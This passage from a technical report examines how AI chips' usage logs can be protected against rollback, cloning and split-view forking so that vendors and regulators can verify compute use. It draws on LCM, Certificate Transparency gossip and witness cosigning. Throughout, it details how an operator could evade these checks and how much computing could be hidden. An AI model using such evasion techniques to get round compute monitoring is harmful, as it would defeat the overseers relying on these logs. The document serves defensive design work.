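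Mazières and Shasha wanted a property that makes a subtle failure obvious. People easily overlook a single out-of-date file, but two colleagues whose changes never reach each other will probably find out in conversation. The property also helps with auditing past operations, because if one user sees a recent operation by another, both had the same view of everything before it. Two receivers of chip logs that compare heads only once a month can therefore still confirm every entry up to the earlier of their two heads.

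### A timeline with two clients

The formal definition builds on linearizability, the usual standard for a service that handles many requests at once. A service is linearizable if all its operations can be placed in one sequence where an operation that finished before another began comes earlier, and every reply is the one the service would have given if it had handled the operations one at a time in that order.

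*Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* (Cachin, shelat and Shraer, 2007) defines fork-linearizability, its preferred name for fork consistency, by giving each client $i$ its own sequence $\pi_i$. This sequence contains all of that client's completed operations and possibly some by other clients, and it meets the same two conditions. The definition also requires that if an operation $o$ appears in both $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, exactly the same operations precede it in both.

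In the timeline below, client A writes numbers to a server and client B reads them. Each step finishes before the next begins.

| Step | Operation | Honest server | Forking server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes 5 | done | done |
| 2 | B reads | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | A writes 9 | done | done |
| 4 | B reads | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | A writes 12 | done | done |
| 6 | B reads | 12 | 5 |

The replies in the last column are not linearizable, because B's read at step 4 came after A had finished writing 9 but did not return 9. They are fork-linearizable, because A's sequence contains the three writes, B's contains the first write and the three reads, and the only operation they share, the first write, comes first in both.

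Now suppose the forking server returns 12 at step 6. The write of 12 must then be in both A's and B's sequences, with the same operations before it in each. A's sequence has the write of 9 before the write of 12, so B's must too. But B's read at step 4 happened between those two writes and returned 5, so no valid order exists for B's sequence. A protocol that enforces fork-linearizability must therefore raise an alarm if the server returns 12, and the server can avoid this only by continuing to hide A's writes from B.

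### Why the users cannot get more

Cachin and colleagues argue that no protocol can do better in this setting. Suppose A was the last client to use the server. The server restores its memory to its state before A's operation and then serves B. B receives exactly what an honest server would have sent if A had never connected. B shares no clock with A and can reach A only through the server, so no cryptography can help B tell the two cases apart.

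The server can also violate a weaker standard such as sequential consistency, which lets a server return old values as long as all clients' operations fit into one sequence that keeps each client's own in order. Suppose A writes to one location and then reads a second, while B writes to the second and then reads the first. The server reports to each client that the location it reads is still empty. A's read must then come before B's write, and B's read before A's write. No single sequence allows both, because each client writes before it reads, but neither client can tell that anything is wrong.

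The limit goes away if the clients can contact each other, or if the server has trusted memory that it cannot reset. As a more modest measure, Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that does nothing except update one file through SUNDR every five seconds. If two users both see the latest update, they know that the server can have separated them only in the last five seconds. The box doesn't have to handle anyone's data or stay online for the file system to work. A receiver that exchanges a checkpoint and a receipt with a chip every hour works similarly, with an interval of an hour instead of five seconds.

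### Why some operations have to wait

Fork-linearizability sometimes requires one client to wait for another, even when the server is honest. Cachin and colleagues prove this by imagining a protocol in which no client ever waits. While A replaces an old value of 5 with 9, A exchanges several messages with the server, and B reads between them. B's first read returns 5 and its last returns 9, so one of the messages must change the answer. A malicious server can let A's write finish and then replay to B its states from just before and just after that message. B reads 5, although A has finished writing 9, and then reads 9. The server has forked the two clients and joined them again, but B cannot distinguish this from an honest server during a slow write. To prevent this, the protocol must make B wait until A has finished. If A's computer crashes during the write, B may wait forever.

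Later designs avoid the wait by cancelling some operations or weakening the guarantee. *Fork-Consistent Constructions From Registers* (Majuntke, Dobre and colleagues) describes a design that cancels an operation when it overlaps with another, and a weaker property that lets two forked clients see one more of each other's operations. *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure* (Li, 2006) proposes a similar relaxation, called fork* consistency, that needs one exchange of messages per operation instead of two. Fork* consistency weakens audits slightly. If all the clients regularly compare what they have seen and find no conflict, they can be sure of everything up to the previous comparison but not up to the latest one. A chip that reports once an hour can handle one receiver at a time, so waiting should not be a serious problem.

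### Lightweight Collective Memory

SUNDR's server has no trusted part, so its users must check everything themselves. An AI chip with genuine firmware can at least be trusted to run its program correctly. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Lorenz, Cachin and Kapitza present LCM, a protocol for a trusted component $T$ running inside an untrusted server. $T$ follows its program but loses its memory at every restart. The server can restart $T$ at any time, supply any old state that $T$ once saved, or run several copies of $T$ at once. The clients that use the service trust one another.

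Each client stores a pair $(t_c, h_c)$, the sequence number of its last operation and the hash that $T$ returned with it. $T$ stores the current sequence number $t$, the current hash $h$, and a table $V$ with one row per client. The row holds the number and hash of that client's last operation, and the number of the last one whose reply the client has acknowledged. When client $i$ requests an operation $o$, the following happens:

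1. The client sends $o$, its identity $i$ and its pair $(t_c, h_c)$, encrypted so that the server can neither read nor alter them.
2. $T$ compares the pair with the client's row in $V$. If they differ, $T$ halts.
3. $T$ raises $t$ by one, carries out the operation, and sets $h = \mathrm{hash}(h \| o \| t \| i)$.
4. $T$ writes the new $t$ and $h$ into the client's row, encrypts its whole state and hands it to the server to save.
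5. $T$ replies with the result, the new pair and the client's old hash. The client checks the old hash against its own, which ties the reply to its request, and stores the new pair.

After a restart, $T$ loads whatever state the server provides and takes $t$ and $h$ from the row with the highest number. It cannot tell by itself whether the state is old, so it relies on the clients' pairs for the memory it lacks.

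Suppose three clients have made seven operations. A made the fourth and seventh, C the fifth, and B the sixth. The server then restarts $T$ from the state saved after the sixth. If A calls next, A sends $(7, h_7)$, but the restored table has $(4, h_4)$ in A's row, so $T$ halts. If B calls first, B sends $(6, h_6)$, which matches. $T$ carries out B's request as a new seventh operation with a different hash, and B gets no warning. The server can now serve A from the original branch and B from the new one. Both tables contain C's pair, $(5, h_5)$, so the server can serve C's next operation from either branch, but it must then keep C on that branch.

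Any old state the server restores lacks at least one operation that some client completed, and that client holds a pair that proves it. The client detects the rollback when it reconnects to the restored copy. Until then, the other clients may not notice anything.

Brandenburger and colleagues say that LCM achieves fork-linearizability, yet none of its clients waits for another. The theorem about waiting doesn't cover servers with a trusted component, but the published pseudocode seems to allow forked clients to rejoin once. Suppose client A writes a value and receives the reply. The server restores the state from before the write, lets client B read the old value, and then sends $T$ a saved copy of A's encrypted request. $T$ accepts the request because the restored table still holds A's earlier pair, and B's next read returns the new value. A's next request reveals the attack because A's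 hash no longer matches. If this reading is right, LCM gives the slightly weaker guarantee that Li describes, and the practical harm is a delay in detection.

### Stable operations and crashes

LCM lets a client learn whether other clients have seen its operations. It treats an operation as stable with respect to another client once that client has completed an operation with a higher number. $T$ calculates from its table the number of the latest operation that is stable among a majority of clients, and includes it in every reply. If three clients have acknowledged operations 12, 9 and 4, then two of the three have reached at least 9, so every operation up to 9 is stable among a majority. All operations stable among a majority fit into a single linearizable sequence.

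In a fork, clients that the server has cut off from the majority stop seeing their operations become stable. They can't tell whether this is because of a fork or because the other clients are idle, but if no new operations have become stable for a week, they have reason to ask the others. A client with no work to do can send dummy operations to keep its information up to date.

An honest server may also crash halfway through a request. If no reply arrives, the client resends the request, marked as a retry. If $T$ crashed before the server saved the new state, the client's pair still matches the table and $T$ carries out the operation as usual. If the crash came after the save, the table is one operation ahead of the client. Because the request is marked as a retry, $T$ does not treat this as an attack and resends the result from a copy in its saved state. LCM thus avoids the false alarms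 that a power cut can cause with a monotonic counter.

### How fast LCM ran

The team tested LCM on a small key-value store running inside Intel SGX on a desktop computer with a Core i7-6700 processor. A separate virtual machine simulated up to 32 clients. They used a standard benchmark with equal numbers of reads and writes on 1,000 objects of 100 bytes each, and measured each data point for 30 seconds.

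| Configuration | Throughput relative to the same SGX store without LCM |
|---|---|
| Batches of up to 16 requests, delayed disk writes | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| One request at a time, delayed disk writes | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| Batches of up to 16 requests, immediate disk writes | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| One request at a time, immediate disk writes | 0.69 |

The third row is a fairer figure than the headline result in the first row for a service that must survive power cuts, because crash recovery depends on immediate writes. LCM adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. With 8 clients, the loss of throughput was 20 per cent for 100-byte objects and 11 per cent for 2,500-byte ones.

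The team also compared LCM with a monotonic counter, which they simulated by pausing at each operation for as long as SGX's own counter takes. That version handled about 12 operations a second, and LCM with batching was 96 to 2,063 times faster. The prototype left out remote attestation and used keys set in advance, but neither should much affect the speed of a running service. Even 12 operations a second is far more than a chip that reports hourly needs, so LCM is useful there mainly because it has outside parties keep track of the log's state.

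### From clients to receivers

Most of LCM's parts have a counterpart in remote checkpointing:

| LCM | AI chip |
|---|---|
| Trusted component $T$ | Logging firmware |
| Untrusted server | Operator's host computer and disk |
| Clients | Receivers |
| Client's pair $(t_c, h_c)$ | Receiver's stored log size and root |
| Operation | Request for a checkpoint |
| Table $V$ | Receipts in the log |
| Stable operation | Entry covered by the heads of most receivers |

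Unlike a chip, $T$ acts only when a client sends a request, and once the reply arrives, the client holds a hash that covers any change to $T$'s state. A chip writes log entries as it works for its operator, without involving a receiver. With one entry a minute and one checkpoint an hour, it writes sixty entries for each one that records contact with a receiver. Until a receiver accepts the next checkpoint, nobody outside holds a hash that covers those sixty entries, so a single receiver can detect only rollbacks to a point before the last checkpoint it accepted. Involving a receiver in every entry would close this gap, but the chip would then stop whenever it lost its connection.

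LCM's clients also need the service, so if $T$ halts or the server discards a message, a client doesn't get its data and will presumably complain. Receivers get only reports from a chip, and the operator loses nothing by ignoring them unless someone penalizes silence. Brandenburger and colleagues leave denial of service out of their model, which is reasonable for a cloud database, but it is one of the chip operator's easiest options.

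LCM's assumption that clients trust each other doesn't hold here either. All of LCM's clients share one secret key with $T$, so any of them could forge $T$'s replies or another client's requests, and an outsider can't verify who wrote a recorded message. A chip vendor and a foreign government are unlikely to accept that. Having the chip and each receiver sign their messages avoids the problem but makes the messages slightly larger.

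The idea of stability seems worth borrowing. A chip could check each receipt against its own log, then include in every report the log size at which each other receiver last sent a valid one. With the operator who alternates between two copies, the vendor would then see that the regulator's last receipt dates from the day of the fork. The regulator's computers might have been down since then, but the vendor could check that by phone. An operator could avoid a stale receipt only by letting both receivers follow the same branch.

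### Forks without a restart

All the forks so far began with an old state. An attacker can also fork a program by cloning it, that is, by running two instances of it at once under the same identity. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) explains why a monotonic counter may not prevent this. Suppose a program reads its saved state only at start-up and checks it against a counter. The attacker starts two instances from the same current state $S_0$, then gives two inputs to one and a third input to the other, which produces two valid histories. Both instances pass the counter check because neither has loaded stale data. This attack works only if the instances overlap. If the second starts after the first has saved its work, the counter forces it to load the newer state, and there is no fork.

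An earlier study examined 72 applications built on SGX and found that an attacker could fork 14 of them by cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters, which protected them from rollback but not from cloning. Another seven never saved any state, so there was nothing to roll back. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis and sorts the attacks by what the attacker gains. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 databases vulnerable, mostly because an attacker could split the users between two instances and show each group different contents. A chip operator who kept one log for the vendor and another for the regulator would be doing the same thing.

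Existing defences against clones are awkward. One blockchain system among the 72 reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, which stops a second instance from starting but leaves no counters for other programs. Briongos and Soriente built a detector that uses the processor's cache, a small fast memory that all programs share. Each instance fills a particular part of the cache with its own data and measures how quickly it can read the data back. A clone uses the same part, pushes the data out and slows the reads. The detector was highly accurate in tests and reduced speed by at most 4 per cent. LCM handles clones without measuring read times, because a client that has used one instance fails the check at the other. Wilde and colleagues list a fixed set of monitoring clients among the known techniques against forking, and note that it makes adding and removing participants harder.

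Whether a chip operator gains from cloning the logging process depends on what each copy measures. If two copies on one chip read the same hardware counter of clock cycles, both record all the work and the operator gains nothing. If each copy counts only its own jobs, the operator can send reports from one and run the hidden jobs on the other. This would be harder to detect than a rollback because the reporting copy never restarts, its log has no unexplained gap, and its time since boot looks normal. Firmware that allows only one logging process and meters the whole chip should prevent this.

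### Work since 2025

Rollback remains an open problem for trusted hardware in general. *Chimera* (2026), a design for confidential services that run on several machines, observes that TEEs still do not guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state. Designers also continue to treat cloning separately or postpone it. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a confidential blockchain, defends against rollback but leaves cloning to future work. *Gyokuro* (2026), a system for checking whether a database holds a given item, describes a server that delivers the item to one instance and answers queries using another that never received it. Its security argument assumes that a separate mechanism detects such forks, both within one machine and between machines.

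Keyfort, from *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), may be the design closest to an AI chip's needs because it is for small devices rather than cloud servers. It treats old software, old state and simultaneous instances as separate threats with separate defences. It prevents state rollback by including a counter value in the saved data, so it needs the kind of protected memory that remote checkpointing is meant to avoid.

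Cloud systems more often rely on other machines. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a pattern several of them share, in which the program combines the hashes of everything it stores into one digest, joins the digest to a counter value, and signs a hash of the result. One of these systems, Nimble, requires developers to mark in their applications which updates matter. *Rollbaccine* (2025) works at the disk level, needs no changes to the application, and ran 208 times faster than Nimble on write-heavy workloads. It also aims to let a program recover from a rollback as though nothing had happened, whereas LCM and remote checkpointing only detect rollbacks.

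Chips in a data centre could in principle protect each other's logs in a similar way, with each chip holding its neighbours' latest heads in working memory. An earlier system, ROTE, does this with protected programs on different hosts. But the operator of an AI data centre usually controls all of its chips, and could switch them off together and restore every log to the same earlier hour. Briongos and Soriente also point out that an attacker can fork ROTE's group during setup unless a trusted administrator supervises. At least one party holding a chip's heads therefore has to be outside the operator's control.

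## Comparing log heads among several receivers

One outside receiver can expose a rollback only if the operator keeps reporting to it and it keeps its records. An operator who shows one branch of the log to a chip vendor and another to a regulator can avoid detection until the two compare heads. A vendor might also quietly drop a report that shows a shortened log, to protect a large customer. A regulator might lose a week of reports in a disk failure, or claim that a chip missed its deadline when the report had arrived on time. Two governments that have agreed to limit training would each be reluctant to rely on a receiver run by the other.

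Forging a report is harder because every report needs the chip's signature. The vendor is the main concern, since it makes the chips and could have kept copies of their private keys.

The people who run public logs of website certificates have worked on much the same problem for over a decade. They have had little success with gossip, in which those who rely on a log exchange heads directly, but rather more success with witnesses.

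### Certificate Transparency and split views

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. Hundreds of certificate authorities can sign one for any site, so an attacker who controls any of them can impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency (CT) exposes false certificates by putting all certificates in public append-only logs. Site owners, or monitoring services acting for them, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

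A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without SCTs. The log also regularly signs its current head. Kong, James and colleagues presented a redesign of the system, *CTng*, in February 2026. They count six loggers, run by organisations such as Google and Cloudflare, and 13 organisations that run monitors.

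A dishonest log can defeat the monitors by keeping two trees. It shows the victim's browser a tree that contains the false certificate and shows everyone else a tree without it. Both trees only grow, so each side's consistency checks succeed. This is called a split view, or a fork. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues) gives the example of a government that intercepts its own citizens' traffic and shows the false certificate only to them.

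Browsers protect themselves by requiring SCTs from more than one log, usually two. But the certificate authority chooses the logs, and it may be the one cheating.

### Gossip between browsers and servers

Chuat and colleagues published their protocols in 2015 and believed they were the first of their kind. Browsers and web servers attach a small gossip message to their ordinary traffic, so the protocol needs no separate network. In the simpler version, the message is the largest signed head the sender has seen. If a browser receives a head whose size differs from that of its own, it requests a consistency proof between the two from the log. If the proof is valid, the browser keeps only the larger head, because any fork that conflicts with the smaller head also conflicts with a larger one that extends it.

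The second version puts two heads and the proof between them in one message. This reduces the number of connections to the log and keeps attackers from flooding servers with junk proofs, since anyone can check the three parts against each other. The team chose to share heads instead of SCTs because every certificate has its own SCT, so a list of the SCTs in a browser would reveal which sites its user had visited.

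*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), an IETF draft, also describes a way to share SCTs. In SCT Feedback, the browser stores the SCTs and certificates that a site shows it, and returns them to the same site on later visits. This reveals no new browsing history to the site, since its cookies could already show that the browser had visited before. The site passes what it collects to auditors. If an attacker impersonates a site for a week with the help of a dishonest log, the attacker will discard the evidence, but the browser keeps resending it, so the real site receives it after the attack ends. Site owners have a reason to take part because they find out about false certificates in their names.

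In STH Pollination, browsers share signed log heads through web servers. CT calls these signed tree heads, or STHs. Browsers leave the heads they have seen on a server and pick up heads that others have left, in the hope that some will reach an auditor. A head can identify a person if few others have it. For example, a log's operator could sign a special head for one browser and then track where it turns up. The draft therefore limits gossip to recent heads and excludes logs that sign new heads too often, so that many browsers share each head.

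The third mechanism, the Trusted Auditor Relationship, is the simplest. The browser sends everything directly to an auditor whom the user trusts with their browsing history.

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes that routers and switches, rather than browsers and servers, collect log heads for comparison. They copy any heads that pass through them unencrypted and send the copies to a separate machine, which asks the log to prove that these are consistent with heads the machine has fetched by another route. A log operator who maintains two conflicting trees cannot tell which router a request relates to, and so doesn't know which tree to use for the proof. The team ran the copying step at 10 gigabits per second. From 20 days of measurements across about 3,500 networks, they estimated that a few well-connected networks could protect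 a significant share of internet users. The method fails if browsers fetch heads over encrypted connections, and it cannot protect a user whose attacker sits between them and the nearest participating router.

### Why browsers still do not gossip

Hardly anyone adopted these protocols. Nordberg and colleagues' draft expired in July 2018. Eight years later, Kong and colleagues write that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for CT, and that CT has no mechanism for checking whether a log shows different trees to different people. Chrome audits a small proportion of SCTs, using queries that hide the certificate among many others, but these audits look for certificates missing from a log.

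Dahlberg and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to client privacy, varying threat models and the difficulty of deployment. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, also object that the whole approach detects an attack only after it happens. An attacker who controls the victim's internet access can block the evidence for as long as the victim uses that connection, and can use the delay to install software that turns off the detection.

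Receivers of chip logs would avoid most of these problems. There would be few of them, they would know one another, and they could exchange heads over connections that the operator cannot block. A chip's log head also reveals nothing about anyone's browsing, although it can reveal information about a fleet of chips.

The receivers need some help from the operator to compare heads. If the vendor's latest head covers 1,040 entries and the regulator's covers 1,000, the heads alone do not show whether they agree, and only the operator's host can produce the proof that connects them. Chuat and colleagues' second message format would suit this case. Whichever receiver gets the proof can store it with both heads, and any other party can check the bundle later. If the operator refuses to provide the proof, the receivers have a reason to inspect the chip.

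### Witnesses

A witness checks each log head before clients rely on it. It stores the latest head it has signed for each log and cosigns a new head only if it extends the stored one. Clients reject any head without enough cosignatures. They can verify the signatures without contacting anyone, so an attacker cannot prevent the check by blocking connections. To fool a client that requires signatures from $W$ witnesses, an attacker must either obtain the keys of $W$ witnesses or show the false head to an honest witness.

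Syta and colleagues designed a protocol, CoSi, to collect signatures from thousands of witnesses. Collecting them one by one worked for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses, but became impractical beyond about 256. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines the contributions from those below it and passes up a single result, so the final signature is typically under 100 bytes however many have signed. It also records which witnesses were missing. With network delays of 200 milliseconds, CoSi collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, and the team tested it with up to 33,000. Adding it to a CT log server took a 315-line change.

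Existing witness networks are so small that they don't need CoSi. Each witness signs separately, in a format published by C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications. Each cosignature covers the log's name, size and root, as well as the time of signing. The current version of the format, *tlog cosignature*, recommends ML-DSA-44 signatures for new deployments, and ten of them take up about 24 kilobytes. A data centre could download them once an hour and use them for all its chips.

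Niels Möller argued on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum that a single cosignature doesn't show anything about a log's history, because it might be the first that the witness ever gave. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. He also noted that if two parties trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. A vendor and a regulator would have this problem if they each appointed their own witnesses.

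Witnesses can also lose their records. According to its documentation, the witness program supplied with Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a small open-source project, keeps its records only in working memory. After a restart, the witness treats every log as new, so somebody could submit an old head as the first. The chip has the same rollback problem, but a witness operator can fix it by keeping the records in an ordinary database on a disk they control.

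### Who runs witnesses today

Sigsum is probably the best model for chip logs, because it stores only signed checksums and leaves the data with its owner. Sigsum describes its witness cosigning as a proactive gossip protocol built into the log. In its threat model, the attacker controls the signer's key, the log, and a few of the witnesses.

In practice, the witnesses are not very independent yet. According to Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, the project's first ready-made policy for production use relies on two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes another network of 15 dedicated devices held by custodians around the world, all backed by Google's TrustFabric team. The same team runs cloud witnesses for development and staging, and a Google page from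 April 2026 described its production witness as still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* announces another witness, from an independent firm, and warns that there are decent odds of bugs.

Relying on these networks for an agreement between governments would be unwise. The parties would presumably want to run their own witnesses anyway, and the software to do so already exists.

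### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose a log has $n$ witnesses, $m$ of them honest, and clients accept a head with at least $k$ cosignatures. A dishonest witness may sign both sides of a fork or refuse to sign anything. Möller worked out which values of $k$ are safe.

An honest witness signs only one side. The attacker's best plan is to show one branch to half of the honest witnesses and the other branch to the rest, and to have all $n - m$ dishonest ones sign both. Each branch then collects

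$(n - m) + m/2 = n - m/2$

signatures. The split view fails if a client demands more than that, so the first condition is

$k > n - m/2$.

(If $m$ is odd, the honest witnesses split unevenly, but the condition picks out the same whole numbers $k$.) The dishonest witnesses might instead all stay silent. Only the honest ones are then left to sign, so the second condition is

$k \leq m$.

Suppose two of ten witnesses are dishonest and sign both branches, while four honest witnesses sign one branch and the other four sign the other. Each branch then has six signatures. A client that requires only six is open to the attack, but requiring seven or eight prevents it. If the client requires nine, the two dishonest witnesses can leave it without a valid head by refusing to sign.

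| Honest witnesses out of ten | Signatures that both branches can reach | Safe values of $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | none |

Together the two conditions require $m > 2n/3$, so more than two thirds of the witnesses must be honest. Möller calculates that a simple majority rule, under which clients accept five signatures out of eight, tolerates only one dishonest witness. If three are dishonest, the branches can get five and six signatures, and clients accept both. He also points out that a log needs at least four witnesses to tolerate the loss of one. If the vendor and the regulator are the only two, both have to sign every head, and either can halt the system by going offline.

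The parties must also coordinate their signature thresholds. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a discussion of an online tutorial, the commenter agwa considers clients that accept any three signatures out of ten. Monitors would then need at least eight to rule out a split view, even if every witness is honest. Dishonest witnesses raise the requirement because they can sign both branches of the log, while honest ones sign only one. If $m$ of $n$ witnesses are honest, the two branches can collect at most $2n - m$ signatures between them, and the two thresholds must add up to more than that. With two dishonest witnesses out of ten, the thresholds must add up to more than 12. If one party accepts three signatures, the other must therefore require all ten, which the eight honest witnesses cannot provide on their own.

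Witnesses need fewer honest members if they communicate with each other. In CTng, monitors forward what they receive to one another within known time limits and then produce a joint signature. This design needs $2f + 1$ monitors to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones, and the base version ran with 32 monitors and tolerated eight. Forwarding seems to reduce the number needed because honest monitors on opposite sides of a fork find out about each other before they sign. For chips, three receivers who compare heads before signing could tolerate one dishonest member, whereas separate witnesses would need a fourth.

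In all these formulas, $n$ should count independent parties. Three witnesses with one parent company may be closer to one witness than to three.

### What changes when a chip signs the log

In CT, the party under suspicion signs the heads itself, so it can sign two conflicting heads a second apart. By contrast, a chip with genuine firmware signs heads only for the log it has loaded, so an operator who wants to maintain two branches must restart the chip each time they switch.

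To maintain a split view with one copy of the logging process, an operator has to restart the chip each time it switches between branches of the log. If the vendor and the regulator each expect a report at least once an hour, an operator with a separate branch for each has to switch about once an hour. If a restart takes five minutes, the chip loses 8 per cent of its working time, and in a training run spread over thousands of chips, each restart may delay the other chips. Neither receiver would ever see a time since boot of much more than an hour. An operator who can run two copies of the logging process avoids these restarts, which is another reason for firmware to forbid it.

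Möller suggested making split views even riskier by requiring a log's operator to commit to a head before learning which witness is asking, so that the operator cannot choose the tree to suit the witness. Chip receivers could hide their identities by sending their challenges through a common relay. An operator with two branches must then guess which receiver is asking, and a wrong guess sends a conflicting head to a receiver that will detect the conflict. If two receivers ask at random and equally often, the operator has about one chance in a thousand of guessing right ten times in a row. The request could no longer include the receiver's stored log size, because that would identify the receiver. The receiver would have to request the consistency proof in a second message, after receiving the signed head.

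### One shared log for many chips

Witnesses could countersign every chip's heads directly, but with a million chips reporting hourly, each witness would have to check 24 million heads a day. Putting all the heads into one shared log and having the witnesses sign only that log would take less work. No published system appears to do this for AI chips. The design below combines the report and checks described earlier with Sigsum's way of storing entries.

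1. The chip sends its signed report to any of the receivers, which checks it in the usual way.
2. The receiver adds an entry for the report to the shared log. A Sigsum entry has 128 bytes, made up of a checksum of the data, a hash of the signer's public key, and a signature.
3. Once an hour, the shared log signs a new head and sends it to the witnesses. Each witness checks that it extends the last one and countersigns it.
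4. The receiver sends the operator the countersigned head and a proof that the entry is under it. These serve as the receipt.
5. The other receivers go through the new entries, fetch the full reports, and look for any chip whose later head does not extend its earlier one.

Each witness now handles 24 heads a day, however many chips there are. The shared log grows by about 3 gigabytes a day, and after a year it contains 8.8 billion entries. A proof that the log contains a particular entry takes at most 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

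With the shared log, an operator can no longer keep the vendor and the regulator on separate branches, because both branches end up in the same list, but someone still has to read that list. As Transparency.dev notes, witnesses don't check what a log's entries contain. If a chip signs two conflicting heads and both enter the shared log, the witnesses will still countersign it, because the shared log has only grown. The receiver that accepts a report should therefore also store its consistency proof, so that others can repeat the check without asking the operator.

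Readers also have to check that the shared log is not showing them an old head. Valsorda forgot this check at first in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the tutorial that prompted agwa's comment, and later added it in 15 lines, using the times in the witnesses' cosignatures.

The shared log limits what a dishonest receiver can do:

| What the receiver tries | What stands in its way |
|---|---|
| Deleting a report after accepting it | Witnesses refuse to sign a log that no longer contains the entry |
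| Denying that a report arrived | The operator shows the receipt |
| Inventing a report | It needs the chip's private key |
| Giving a report an earlier date | Witnesses have already signed a head from that time without it |
| Ignoring a report on arrival | The operator sends it to another receiver |
| Agreeing with the operator to discard a report before logging it | Nothing |

In the last case, the operator and the receiver both want to suppress the report, and no honest party sees it. Sending every report to at least two receivers with different interests would make such collusion harder.

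### What the heads give away

The size and timing of checkpoints may reveal little about the private build records Mih has in mind, but a public list of every chip's heads reveals more. Anyone could count the distinct keys to learn how many chips were in use. A hundred thousand new keys in one week would suggest that a new data centre had opened, and a gap in their reports would suggest a power cut.

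Log sizes can also reveal how busy a chip is. If the firmware writes ten entries a second at full load and none when idle, a log that grows by 36,000 entries in an hour shows that the chip ran at full load for the whole hour. The firmware can avoid this by writing entries at a fixed rate regardless of load, for instance by combining each minute's records into one entry. The size then shows only how long the chip has been on. Mih mentions padding the log with reserved entries for the same purpose but does not define a scheme.

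A hash alone does not hide the chip's identity, because the vendor, and perhaps customs officials, have lists of keys or serial numbers and could hash each one to look for matches. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses and solved it with a verifiable random function (VRF), a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone can verify with the public key. An outsider with a list of addresses therefore can't test them against the log. Each of his entries contains 64 bytes of VRF output and a 32-byte hash of the content.

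For chips, the input could be the chip's identity and the current hour. Outsiders then couldn't link one hour's entry to the next, but a receiver with the VRF results could still follow each chip. A VRF has only one valid output for each input, so if each chip may submit only one report an hour, two different entries with the same output would also show that something is wrong, without revealing which chip is involved. For this to work, all receivers would have to use the same VRF key and agree on who holds it.

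None of this hides the total number of chips. A shared log that grows by a million entries an hour serves about a million chips, and even witnesses who see only the log's heads can work that out. Dummy entries would make outsiders' estimates less accurate. A government that considers its chip count a military secret might still refuse to take part, or agree only if its entries were pooled with those of many other countries.

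### Entries that no receiver saw

A false certificate has to reach a browser to do any damage, and the browser then has a signed promise from the log that it can show to others. Gossip relies on this kind of evidence. Hidden computing gives outsiders no comparable evidence, because only the operator needs the results.

Suppose a chip's log has reached 1,500 entries. The vendor's latest head covers 1,400 of them, another receiver's covers 1,200, and the regulator's covers 1,000. The operator restores the chip's state at entry 1,000, lets it run to 1,100, and reports only to the regulator. The regulator cannot detect the fork alone, because the new head is a valid extension of the one it already holds. When the receivers compare heads, they discover the fork because the operator cannot connect the regulator's new head to the vendor's.

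The vendor's head proves that the chip had written 400 entries after the first thousand, but it does not contain those entries. Unless the reports included a meter reading, the receivers know that these 400 entries are missing but not how much work they recorded. The receivers know nothing about the last 100 entries, from 1,401 to 1,500.

A more careful operator would restore the state at 1,400. Every head that any receiver holds is then consistent with the new log, and the 100 entries disappear without a trace. If $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the sizes of the latest heads that the receivers hold, and the operator restores a state of size $m$, comparing heads can expose the rollback only if

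$m < \max(c_1, c_2, \ldots)$.

If four receivers each collected a log head once an hour, staggered fifteen minutes apart, and the operator answered every request, their newest head would never be more than fifteen minutes old. A single honest receiver that requested a head every fifteen minutes would have one just as recent.

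## How much computing can be hidden between checkpoints

Even when several receivers compare log heads, an operator can erase whatever a chip has logged since the newest head that any of them holds. The amount of computing this could hide depends on how many chips the operator has, how fast they are, and how long they can go without reporting. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for AI chip logs, so the estimates below are simple derivations with illustrative figures.

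### One offline window

The offline window is the longest time a chip may run without a receiver accepting a checkpoint from it. Suppose an operator has $N$ chips that each carry out $P$ operations per second, and the window lasts $W$ seconds. The operator hides the most by running every chip at full speed from one checkpoint until just before the next, then restoring all the logs to where they stood at the first. The number of hidden operations is at most

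$N \times P \times W$.

An H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Training runs reach only part of this peak because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, reports that runs commonly reach around 50 per cent. At a slightly lower 40 per cent, each chip performs $P = 4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips need about 29 days for $10^{25}$ operations, and 100,000 chips need 2.9 days.

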